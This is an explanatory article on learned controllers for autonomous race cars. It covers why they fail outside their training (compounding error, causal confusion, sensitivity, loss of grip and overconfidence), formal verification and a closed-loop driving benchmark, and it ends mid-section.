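# Learned driving controllers in unfamiliar and emergency situations, and formal verification for autonomous race cars

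## Learned controllers, autonomous race cars and formal guarantees

Autonomous race cars drive around a track without a human driver, and range from one-tenth-scale models to full-size single-seaters that exceed 250 km/h. The controller, which machine-learning researchers call a "policy", is the program that turns a car's sensor readings, or an estimate of its position and speed, into steering, throttle and braking commands. A learned controller is, or contains, a neural network, a function whose many adjustable numbers engineers fit to data instead of setting by hand. Such controllers can drive well in situations that resemble their training but may behave unpredictably in others. Formal verification provides firmer assurance than a good driving record because it proves mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a stated property in every case the assumptions cover.

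### One cycle of the control loop

A driverless car repeats a cycle of sensing, estimating, planning and acting many times a second. The Dallara AV-21, a full-size single-seater, is a good example because two of the teams that raced it published detailed descriptions of their software. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (Betz, Betz and colleagues, 2022) describes the system of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and *er.autopilot 1.0* (Raji, Caporale and colleagues, 2023) describes that of TII EuroRacing, a mostly Italian team.

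For sensing, three lidars, which measure distance by laser, deliver a cloud of points 20 times a second, and cameras, radars, satellite receivers and motion sensors add more readings. Betz and colleagues point out that at 60 m/s the car travels 3 m between the first and last points of a single cloud. Estimation turns the readings into a state, which is the position, heading and speed of the car and of any opponent. Both teams use a Kalman filter, which predicts the state from a simple model of motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Planning produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed attached to every point. TUM's planner looks about 5 s ahead and should deliver a new trajectory every 150 ms. Acting means following the trajectory, and the control module of Raji and colleagues does this with 100 commands a second, so at their top speed of 75 m/s the car travels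 0.75 m between commands.

Once the car has moved, the sensors pick up a changed scene and the cycle starts again. Engineers call the controller and the car together the closed loop, because each command changes the controller's next input. A slightly wrong steering command matters little on its own, but it changes the car's position slightly, and the next command starts from there.

A neural network can perform any or all stages of this cycle. *AARK* (2024), an open toolkit for racing research, divides the usual software into perception, localisation and mapping, planning, and control. In a modular design, engineers build those parts separately and connect them. An end-to-end controller is a single trained model that turns sensor data into a planned path or driving commands.

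There is a lot of room between the two. At the small end, a network may supply a single number. Pure pursuit is an old steering rule which Jardali, Pushp and colleagues (2025), in *From Zero to High-Speed Racing*, used on a full-size car at up to 205 km/h. It aims the car at a point on the desired path some distance ahead:

δ = arctan(2L sin α / d)

Here δ is the steering angle, L the distance between the axles, α the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the target point, and d the look-ahead distance. A short d keeps the car close to the path but tends to make it oscillate at high speed, while a long d makes it cut corners. In *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026), a network adjusts d and the rule computes the steering angle. The network was trained in simulation on one track and then completed repeated laps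 on unseen tracks. It also completed full laps on a real one-tenth-scale car with a speed cap of 5 m/s, which a fixed d did not do reliably. The paper's wider comparisons were not strictly like for like.

How much of the controller is learned greatly affects how hard it is to prove properties of the car. If a network can only choose d within fixed bounds, the rest of the steering law can still be analysed with ordinary algebra, but there is no such law to analyse when a network maps camera images straight to a steering angle.

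### Imitation learning and reinforcement learning

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert driving, pairing what the car sensed with what the expert did. The expert may be a human or a slower program that plans well. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its commands come close to the expert's across all the pairs, typically by minimising the sum of squared differences. This doesn't require crashing a car. The main weakness is the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of situations in the training data. A good driver seldom gets into trouble, so the data contain few examples of getting out of it. Bad demonstrations also harm training. In 2025, TEA Lab, Ivan Ruchkin's group at the University of Florida, presented a method that uses anomaly detection to improve imitation learning for racing.

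Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward at each step. A training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the expected total of future rewards. The engineer specifies the desired driving only through the reward. In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026), the reward includes terms for high speed (weight 0.6), low speed (−0.5) and track limits (0.2). Training took 250,000 steps on a simulated 2.469 km Berlin circuit with 17 turns, and the simulated tests added a second circuit at Modena. In *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025), the main reward is for progress along the centre of the track, with penalties for breaking constraints. A penalty for leaving the track discourages the network from doing so but doesn't rule it out.

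Through trial and error, a controller can learn driving techniques that nobody programmed. In *Race to Recovery* (2026), a network trained in simulation to drive fast laps learned to drift. The same network was then trained to recover from a loss of control and finally tested on a physical one-tenth-scale car. Much of this work runs into trouble when it moves to a physical car, because the car behaves differently from the simulation, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* describes earlier work that overcame this gap. A network trained under randomly varied simulated physics drove a real model car with no further training and beat both a conventional controller and an expert human using a remote control.

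### The cars and the series

The small cars belong to F1TENTH, also written F1/10 and now called RoboRacer. In *F1TENTH*, O'Kelly, Mangharam and colleagues (2020) describe it as a cheap platform with matching simulators, where laboratories can try out learning algorithms quickly and safely. The Indy Autonomous Challenge and the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) use full-size cars. In both series, the organisers provide identical cars and the teams write the software. The figures below for the AV-21 come from Raji and colleagues and Betz and colleagues, and those for its successor, the AV-24, come from Jardali and colleagues. The figures for the EAV24 come from Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*.

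| Car | Series | Build | Speed in the teams' own runs | Main sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1TENTH / RoboRacer | F1TENTH races, laboratories | 1:10 remote-controlled car | up to 5 m/s (18 km/h) in the look-ahead test above | lidar scanner, stereo camera |
| AV-21 | Indy Autonomous Challenge | Indy Lights chassis, 390 hp | about 270 km/h | 3 lidars, 3 radars, 6 cameras, 2 satellite receivers |
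| AV-24 | Indy Autonomous Challenge | Indy Lights chassis, 488 hp | 260 km/h | 3 lidars, 2 radars, 6 cameras, 3 satellite receivers |
| EAV24 | A2RL | Super Formula chassis, 550 hp | about 250 km/h | 3 lidars, 4 radars, 7 cameras, satellite receiver, optical speed sensor |

An autonomous "race" may have only one or two cars on the track at a time. About thirty teams entered the first Indy Autonomous Challenge, and nine progressed to real cars. The organisers had planned a ten-car race at Indianapolis in October 2021, but weather, logistics and the teams' readiness reduced it to solo laps with two static obstacles. At Las Vegas the following January, two cars at a time took turns overtaking each other at increasing speeds. A2RL came closer to ordinary motorsport in April 2024, with eight teams at the Yas Marina Circuit in Abu Dhabi and a four-car final, which TUM won. In September 2026 driverless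 cars raced in Italy, in what Euronews called a European first (*Driverless race cars compete in Italy in Europe's first autonomous multi-car race*, 2026). Students often come to these series from Formula Student Driverless, where teams build smaller cars. *The Autonomous Software Stack of the FRED-003C* (Demeter, Puskás and colleagues, 2025) describes student software that became the basis of an A2RL entry.

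In *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024), the MIT-Pitt-RW team judged the Indy series still far from challenging a human racing driver. TUM's best lap at Yas Marina that year, 118.985 s, was within 10% of the time of Daniil Kvyat, a professional driver. Johannes Betz of TUM gave newer figures in a June 2026 talk, and the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 published an edited transcript, *慕尼黑工大Johannes Betz 教授*. In tests with Mercedes-AMG, his group's latest system beat a Mercedes test driver by 2.6 s and lost to the Formula 1 driver George Russell by about 1.5 s a lap. These are the group's own results. Betz added that nobody had yet shown an autonomous car to be faster than humans on a real track with other cars around it.

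### Which parts of a race car's software are learned

According to the teams' papers, no single neural network drives these cars. TUM's software for the AV-21 had three main learned parts: a network that finds cars in the lidar point cloud, another that finds them in camera images, and a third that predicts where an opponent will go. Conventional methods handled the rest. An optimiser computed the fastest line around the track in advance, a graph search chose the trajectory, and model predictive control followed it. Model predictive control uses equations of motion to work out the best sequence of commands over the next few seconds, applies the start of that sequence, and then solves the problem again from the new state.

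The team also had backups for the learned parts. The lidar network could detect only the kinds of object in its training data, which contained nothing but race cars, so it would have missed debris. Betz and colleagues therefore ran a second detector alongside it that groups nearby points and can pick up any kind of object. When a quality measure indicated a problem with the prediction network, the software instead assumed that the opponent would keep its speed and hold its line. The team also tried a network that continued learning during the race, but left it out because it was not robust enough.

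By the A2RL final, a smaller share of the software was learned. Among the modules that Hoffmann and colleagues describe, only the lidar detector is a neural network. Filters cut the lidar point cloud from 200,000 points to 4,000, which the network processes in 19.8 ms. Prediction uses geometric rules based on the fastest line. The planner generates many candidate trajectories, each covering 4 s, discards those that break limits on curvature, track boundaries, speed or acceleration, and picks the best-scoring of the rest. Jardali and colleagues report that Indiana University's car, which reached 260 km/h at Las Vegas, found opponents by clustering radar points, tracked them with a Kalman filter and steered by model predictive control.

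Betz explained in his talk, 雷峰网 reports, that reinforcement learning was the easy choice of software, but that every mistake in a million-dollar car at 300 km/h means a crash. Avoiding it seems sensible for a racing team, but it also means that the success of full-size cars is poor evidence for the safety of learned steering. The evidence on that comes mostly from simulators and one-tenth-scale cars.

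Conventional software does not guarantee safety. In another A2RL event, TUM's car hit an opponent while trying to overtake. The car's conventional software had predicted that the opponent would head for the inside of the corner and planned to follow behind, but the opponent braked earlier than expected. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the collision to predicting only one trajectory for an opponent that could have done several things.

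### Why researchers race, and how a track differs from a road

Ordinary driving stays well within the limits of a car's tyres and brakes. Emergencies push a car closer to those limits, but they are so rare that a test car can drive a long way on public roads without meeting one. A racing car works near its limits on every lap, often with an opponent close by. In *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022), the TUM team gave evasion manoeuvres and unstructured scenarios as its academic reasons for entering the competition. The cars carry no passengers and the course is closed. Gan and Labi (2026), in *High-Speed Driverless Racing*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, argue that racing therefore allows tests of rare and extreme situations that would be too risky on public roads. Lap time is also a simple measure of success, and a controller that stays safe by driving very slowly will score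 badly on it.

A track leaves out much of what makes roads difficult. It has no pedestrians or junctions, teams map it beforehand to within centimetres or so, and cars take the same corners every lap. Racing is harder in other ways. Betz and colleagues observe that, without lanes or ordinary traffic rules, an opponent's possible positions a few seconds ahead can fill the whole width of the track. The opponent is also trying to win. Race cars differ from road cars too, even in their tyres, which are slicks that grip poorly when cold. Engineers call the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work its operational design domain, and a guarantee for one such domain does not automatically carry over to another. Gan and Labi attach this caveat to the lessons they draw from racing for roads.

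### Testing and proof

In his talk, Betz showed a side-by-side overtake at Yas Marina and said that the manoeuvre works nine times in ten, while the tenth attempt will very likely end in a crash. Testing gives this kind of knowledge, since each run samples one case. Suppose a car completes 1,000 laps without a crash. If the laps are independent and resemble future laps, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a crash is below about 0.3% a lap. This is useful, but it still allows for a crash about every 330 laps, and it depends heavily on both assumptions. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that every opponent in their simulated races ran a version of TUM's own software, so the tests risked missing what a rival with different software might do.

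Formal verification starts from a safety property (a precise statement of what must never happen) and a plant model (the equations that describe how the car moves). For example, a model car drives straight at a wall at no more than 5 m/s and must never come within 0.3 m of it. The controller commands full braking when the wall is 4 m away. If the brakes respond within 0.1 s, the car does not speed up in the meantime, and braking then slows it at a rate of at least 4 m/s², the car travels at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 m before the brakes act and 5²/(2 × 4) = 3.125 m afterwards. The total is at most 3.625 m, so the car stops at least 0.375 m from the wall. Without a test run, this calculation covers the infinitely many combinations of speeds up to 5 m/s, delays up to 0.1 s and decelerations of at least 4 m/s².

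If dust on the floor limits braking to 3 m/s², the same calculation gives a stopping distance of 4.67 m, and the car hits the wall. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about braking no longer holds. Hoffmann and colleagues cite measurements from real race tracks in which grip commonly varied by 50% around a track. TEA Lab therefore separates verification, which obtains the guarantee, from validation, which measures how far the guarantee applies to the real world.

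A neural network makes the first job much harder. The braking rule above is one line long, but a network may combine thousands of numbers to produce each command, and each command changes the next input. Verification software has to compute the reachable set, which is all the states the car could be in at a given time, and check that none of them violates the property.

Someone who must obtain or judge such a guarantee first asks why learned controllers fail in situations outside their training, and how to measure those failures in emergencies such as the collision at Imola in 2026. They then specify the controller, the plant model and the property, because the proof will apply only to those three. The proof may cover a fixed time, as in a verification study of the F1/10 car, or have no time limit, and camera images complicate both kinds. While the car drives, a run-time monitor can check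 the controller or the assumptions of the proof, and a safety filter can change or replace a command that could lead to an unsafe state. Finally, the engineer has to find out whether the assumptions still hold on the real track or road.

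## Why learned controllers fail in situations they were not trained on

When TEA Lab let neural networks drive its race cars from raw camera images, some runs ended in a crash, which the lab blamed on "the brittle nature of deep learning". Brittleness can refer to several faults that need different remedies, such as gradually drifting off the racing line or braking for the wrong reason. These faults mostly appear under distribution shift, when the situations a controller encounters in use differ from those it was trained on.

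### Compounding error

Suppose a network has learned to steer from a driver who always stays near the middle of the track. In one corner it steers slightly too little, and the car runs half a metre wide. The training data include few examples from that position, so the next command is likely to be worse. The car then moves further out, where there are even fewer examples.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast the damage can grow. Let ε be the probability that the network's command differs from the expert's, measured in situations the expert gets into. Let each step of driving cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. Then

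J(network) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of at most ε at each. After a mistake, the car may stay in unfamiliar territory for the rest of the run, with a penalty of up to 1 for each of up to T steps. Multiplying T, ε and T gives an upper bound of εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is 10 s of driving at ten commands a second, the extra cost can reach 0.001 × 100² = 10, equivalent to ten completely bad steps. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the figure would be εT = 0.1. A faster control loop makes the bound worse. At 100 commands a second and the same ε, 10 s contain 1,000 steps and the bound is 1,000, equivalent to every step being completely bad, so it guarantees nothing. Some problems reach this worst-case quadratic growth, but a car that tends to return to its line will do much better.

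Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The first network learns from the expert's driving. The network then drives, and the expert labels every situation it gets into with the command the expert would have given. A new network learns from the old and new data combined, and the cycle repeats. The later datasets therefore include situations caused by the learner's mistakes, along with the expert's commands for recovering from them.

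After enough rounds, one of the networks has an extra cost of roughly uεT, where ε is the error in situations the networks reach and u is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a step or so, u is about 1 and the example above gives 0.1. But in emergencies, one wrong command can often cause a loss of control that no expert could correct, such as a spin. Then u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

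Ross and colleagues tested the idea in a kart-racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off at any point. More laps of expert driving didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting free.

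DAgger requires the expert to label situations after the event, which is awkward for a human who steers partly by feel. It also requires the half-trained network to drive, which is very expensive in a full-size race car, though not in a game. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss (an error measure shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), which neural network training generally lacks. The kart's controller, by contrast, was a simple linear function of the pixels.

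The εT² bound also assumes that the network usually gives exactly the expert's command, which is more realistic for buttons than for steering. Steering angles are continuous, so a network is almost always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in some systems where disturbances die out on their own and the expert is smooth and consistent. It happens because the learner doesn't know the system's equations, and its data fit two different systems equally well. Any smooth, deterministic imitator that copies the expert closely enough will destabilise one of the two.

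These systems are specially constructed, and an ordinary car on a dry road need not behave like them. The theorem also has exceptions that are useful in practice. Errors need not grow exponentially if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out, and in the group's experiments a network did better when it committed to a short sequence of commands at a time, a technique known as action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both ideas. The group also proved that when the system itself is unstable, as a drifting car is, no algorithm that learns only from expert recordings can rule out exponential error growth.

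An engineer can recognise compounding error when the network's commands closely match the expert's on recorded laps, but the car moves steadily further from the expert's line when the network drives. To test for this in a simulator, the engineer can put the car back on the line every second or so. If the failures mostly vanish, accumulated error was causing them.

### Shortcuts and causal confusion

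Recordings of an expert driver show what the driver did but not why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera image that includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings can achieve a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so a network that relies on the light never starts to brake. If the dashboard is masked out, the network has to learn to brake in response to a pedestrian in front of the car.

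Past motion is a less obvious cue of the same kind. De Haan and colleagues reproduced an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V using two networks with the same design, one of which also received the car's recent path.

| Measure | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
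| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary too much to be strong evidence on their own, but all three driving measures show the same pattern. A driver's next command is usually close to the previous one, so a network can score well on recordings by copying previous commands. When the network is driving, those commands are its own, so copying them makes it continue whatever it was doing, including its mistakes.

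If extra information improves a network's score on recordings but makes its driving worse, that is a strong sign that the network relies on a misleading cue. A more direct test is to change only the suspect cue, for instance by covering the light or giving the network a false recent path. If the driving command changes when it shouldn't, the network depends on that cue.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden. The engineer then looks for the right subset to hide, either by asking the expert about situations where versions of the network with different inputs hidden disagree, or by letting those versions drive and comparing their rewards. In their tests, this needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger. But the number of subsets doubles with each added input, so the method suits a few meaningful inputs better than a million pixels.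 *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), in a survey of remedies, describes a cruder approach that hides the car's past motion at random during training.

The problem is still unsolved. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model can get competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and a navigation instruction, without any view of the road. I think this reflects a flaw in the tests at least as much as in the models, because ordinary driving is so regular that a shortcut can go unnoticed until it causes a failure.

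### Sensitivity to small changes

A network can also give very different commands for inputs that look nearly the same. The usual measure of this is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. Here π is the controller and the bars measure the size of a difference. Take a controller that steers by its distance from a wall, with L = 0.5 radians per metre. A sensor error of 2 cm can change the steering angle by at most 0.01 radians, or about 0.6°, which an engineer can probably live with.

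For camera images, the same inequality can be almost useless. If an image has 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 and each changes by 0.01, the difference is barely visible, but the distance between the two images is 0.01 × √100,000, or about 3.2. Even with L = 1, the inequality allows the steering angle to change by 3.2 radians, far more than the front wheels can turn. The true L is also hard to compute. A common shortcut is to multiply together an upper limit for each layer of the network. For ten layers that can each at most double a difference, this gives 1,024, although the true L may be far lower.

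A small L does not guarantee safe driving, because L only limits how much the command can change when the input changes. A controller that always steers straight ahead has L = 0 and leaves the track at the first corner. A modest L also does not guarantee that deviations stay small, because they depend on the car's motion as well as the controller. If the two together enlarge a deviation by 5% at every step, it grows about 130 times larger in 100 steps. Sometimes a small L is even undesirable. When an obstacle is dead ahead, the car can pass it on the left or the right. If the controller's command varies smoothly from one to the other as the obstacle's position varies, the car must steer straight at the obstacle for some position in between.

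An overly sensitive controller often changes its steering abruptly between almost identical camera frames. An engineer can test for this by replaying a recorded lap many times, adding random changes no larger than the sensor's normal noise, and measuring how much the commands vary. Little variation suggests the controller is not too sensitive, but random noise may never produce the most harmful small change.

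### Emergencies at the limit of grip

A tyre generates sideways force by travelling at a slight angle, called the slip angle, to the direction it points. At small slip angles α, the force is roughly F = Cα, where C is the tyre's stiffness. The force cannot rise much above μN, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and N is the load on the tyre. Once the force reaches this limit, the tyre is saturated, and steering more does not increase the turning force.

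Suppose the front axle has a stiffness of 80,000 N per radian and carries a load of 6,000 N. On dry asphalt with μ = 1, the linear formula reaches the limit of 6,000 N at a slip angle of 4.3°. At twice that angle it gives 12,000 N, but real tyres deliver at most 6,000 N. On a slippery road with μ = 0.4, the limit is 2,400 N, which the formula reaches at only 1.7°. The highest steady speed through a corner of 50 m radius, √(μgR), falls from 22 m/s to 14 m/s.

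A network trained on ordinary driving learns that more steering means more turning. When the car runs wide on ice, the network is likely to add steering, which no longer helps and may make the car swerve if the tyres suddenly grip again. Berntorp, Quirynen and Di Cairano (2019) warn in *Steering of Autonomous Vehicles Based on Friction-Adaptive Nonlinear Model-Predictive Control* that commands that are safe on asphalt can destabilise a car on a slippery surface, and that the controller usually doesn't know the surface in advance. In a log of this failure, the steering angle increases while the car's rate of turn stays flat or falls.

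The equations used to model a car can miss the same situations as the training data. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing via Trajectory Guidance* that tyres behave highly nonlinearly at the friction limit. But their vehicle equations use F = Cα, in which the tyre's sideways force F grows in proportion to its slip angle α and never saturates. They also penalise the car's rate of turn and sideways slide during training, which should discourage the network from entering the region where the formula is wrong.

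Data from driving at the limit of tyre grip are scarce because sensible drivers avoid it. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) used more than 8,000 hours of driving from NVIDIA, of which only 5%, or about 400 hours, was on snow or ice. Even in those hours, tyres presumably reached the limit rarely, because people slow down on snow.

*Physics Embedded Neural Network Vehicle Model and Applications in Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers varied the friction of a circular track. Every controller followed its path perfectly when the friction coefficient μ was above 0.7, and every one lost control at 0.4. Between those values, a controller with a plain neural network as its vehicle model did worse than one whose network had physical equations built in, and the gap was large on slippery surfaces.

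Learned models can still be useful at the limit of grip. In 2019 a Stanford group under Christian Gerdes presented a neural network that uses a car's last few states and commands to predict how it will move. A conventional control law then uses the predictions to steer. Kubota (2019), in *Neural network helps autonomous car learn to handle the unknown*, reports that the network was trained on 200,000 trajectories computed from physics, plus real driving at Thunderhill Raceway in California and on an icy track near the Arctic Circle. The network's inputs did not include how slippery the road was, but the car's recent motion contains that information, since the same steering angle turns a car less on ice. The group's Volkswagen GTI lapped Thunderhill about as well with the network as with a physics-based controller.

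Stanford News (2019) also compared the system's performance to that of an experienced racing driver. The comparison is indirect, because the human in Kubota's account was a skilled amateur whose lap times matched those of the physics-based controller in a different car. *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry* (Spielberg, 2022) reports that the network predicted motion better than the physics model on high-friction data, low-friction data and the two combined. The physics model did worst on the combined data, where it had to use one average set of parameters for both asphalt and ice. In later work, the group put a network inside a model predictive controller and raced on ice to within 20 cm.

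Recent history helps here because the network predicts the car's present motion, which past steering commands cause. It did such harm in the Grand Theft Auto experiment because the network there predicted the expert's next decision, which past commands accompany but do not cause.

Other groups have had similar success. In *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting* (2024), Broadbent, Weber and colleagues found that a full-size drifting car followed its path significantly better with a learned tyre model than with a standard physical one when the front brakes were on. *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (2021) trained a vehicle model on just 70 minutes of driving, and the model remained accurate at friction values absent from the training data, though on the same track. The Stanford researchers stress that their network does poorly in conditions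 it was not trained on, so their success is good evidence that suitable data help, but not that a network can do without them.

### Confidence on unfamiliar input

A human driver who hits black ice at least knows that something is wrong. A network that outputs a steering angle produces one for any input, even a picture of a kitchen, without indicating that the angle may be unreliable. The NVIDIA model that Naumann and colleagues trained likewise outputs a single path, with no alternatives and no estimate of uncertainty.

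Networks that choose between options usually give a percentage for each. With two options, the winning option's percentage is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead in score over the other. A lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. In many common networks, the scores grow roughly in proportion as an input moves far away from the training data, so the lead tends to grow too. Confidence can therefore approach 100% on the inputs least like the training data. To detect this, engineers compare confidence with error on deliberately unfamiliar inputs. If error rises and confidence doesn't fall, the percentage can't be used to flag unfamiliar inputs, and the car needs a separate detector.

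Some newer driving models explain their plans in words, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the plan is sound. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered better did not tend to plan better paths, though 13 models is a small sample for a correlation and the reference paths were synthetic. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) reached a compatible result by another method, finding that such models planned from a shortcut in their text input and bypassed their own stated reasoning.

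### Whether larger models and more data are enough

Training larger networks on more data can reduce some of these failures. A larger and more varied dataset contains more examples of recoveries, and it breaks up accidental pairings such as the one between the brake light and braking. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that driving in closed-loop simulation improved as training error fell, and developers can lower that error by adding computing power and data.

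Naumann and colleagues trained camera-based models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. With more data, predictions of position 3 s ahead kept getting more accurate, but lane-keeping in a simulator stopped improving after 256 hours, at about 1 km between departures from the road. They attribute this partly to the distribution shift that DAgger addresses. From the smaller model's trend, they estimate that improving prediction by a further 5%, or less than 5 cm, would take about 273,000 more hours of driving, and similar estimates had tended to be too optimistic. A larger model matched the smaller one's best accuracy with 63% less data.

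The 1 km figure may not generalize, because both models were small, the simulator tests covered only two highway scenarios, and simulated images differ from real ones. Still, the two studies together show that better prediction only sometimes leads to better driving, so developers have to measure driving performance directly.

The theory suggests that more data of the same kind may help less than expected, because it lowers ε but leaves T² unchanged. In the earlier example, ε has to fall a hundredfold to bring the bound down from 10 to 0.1. A shortcut that holds throughout a dataset will also hold throughout one ten times larger from the same source. The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount, and *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

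When a model is tested in the same cities it was trained in, it can rely on local cues without anyone noticing. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially when models were tested in new cities. Pretraining on unlabelled images reduced the drop in several settings but did not remove it. Further training can also do harm. Chembu and colleagues found that models adapted for driving scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on causal questions than the general-purpose models they came from, and that the design of the later training, not model size, explained the variation in these drops.

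### Unpredictable without being random

Most driving networks are deterministic, even though engineers often call these failures unpredictable. Once the parameters are fixed after training, the same input gives the same command, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Some controllers deliberately draw random numbers, such as the diffusion policies that Simchowitz and colleagues tested, but in their main theorem the error grows exponentially even though everything is deterministic.

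A learned controller's behaviour in a new situation is hard to predict because nobody can work it out by inspecting the network's millions of parameters. Sensor input is also never exactly the same twice, so two laps that start a centimetre apart can end differently, which looks random to the team watching.

A deterministic fault is easier to diagnose than a random one. If the car recorded its inputs, an engineer can replay them to reproduce the bad command, then change one thing at a time to find the cause. A fixed network is also a mathematical function, so formal verification can, at least in principle, apply to it.

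## Measuring failures in new and emergency situations

An engineer can explain one bad command by replaying a recorded failure, but to measure how often a controller will fail when the situation changes, the engineer has to let it drive and compare the result with something. Without a comparison, if a controller crashes on 40% of the routes in a new test, the engineer can't tell whether the routes are unfamiliar to it or just hard.

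### Pairs of routes that differ in one respect

Much of the research on closed-loop driving uses CARLA, an open simulator in which a controller receives simulated sensor data and its commands move a simulated car. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out that the usual CARLA tests reuse scenarios from training, so a controller can pass them from memory. They built 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 m, on a large simulated map. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and traffic, but one uses standard CARLA content and the other makes one change, such as replacing a pedestrian who crosses the road with a pig. The changes come from 17 new types of scenario, which developers may not train on under the test's rules.

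The group tested seven learned controllers and one set of hand-written rules, each with three random seeds. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes without a serious fault.

| Controller | Main input | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
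| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The seven learned controllers' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. In absolute terms, their average success rate fell from about 63% to 48%, or 15 percentage points. Orion lost the least but still completed fewer than half of the changed routes, so a small fall doesn't mean good driving. PlanT 2.0 was the best learned controller on familiar routes but lost the most, so an engineer who chose by familiar routes alone would have picked the wrong controller.

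The hand-written rules lost only 1.8%, but this is poor evidence that rules cope better with unfamiliar situations, because the program reads the exact state of the simulated world and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios. Its score mainly shows that the routes are solvable. PlanT 2.0 is a more useful comparison because it also receives exact object positions. Its success rate still fell by almost a third, so perception errors cannot explain all of the failures.

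### Which changes cause the failures

The results by category cover only the four controllers that drove reliably on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. Instead of the success rate used above, the score is the harmonic mean 2SD/(S + D), where S is the success rate and D is a driving score that deducts points for faults, so it is low if either number is low. The percentages below therefore can't be compared with the 22.8% above.

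| What the changed route requires | Example | Average relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that training rarely or never showed | waiting at a completely blocked road | 53.6% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | roadworks without the usual sign | 33.6% |
| Braking for something unfamiliar | an animal, a stop sign with a sticker on it | 7.2% |
| Ignoring something harmless | roadworks in another lane | about 4% |

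In the blocked-road test, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car should stop and wait 60 s for the simulator to remove them. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5%, although it was given the position of every object. TransFuser++'s score fell the least, by 26.7%. In one of its failures, it correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

Another test puts a large wall across the road. In four cases out of five, the wall has a full-size picture of a road printed on it. All four controllers' scores fell from about 100 points to 0. In one run, SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and identified a car in the picture. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, although the picture doesn't change the distances its lidar measures.

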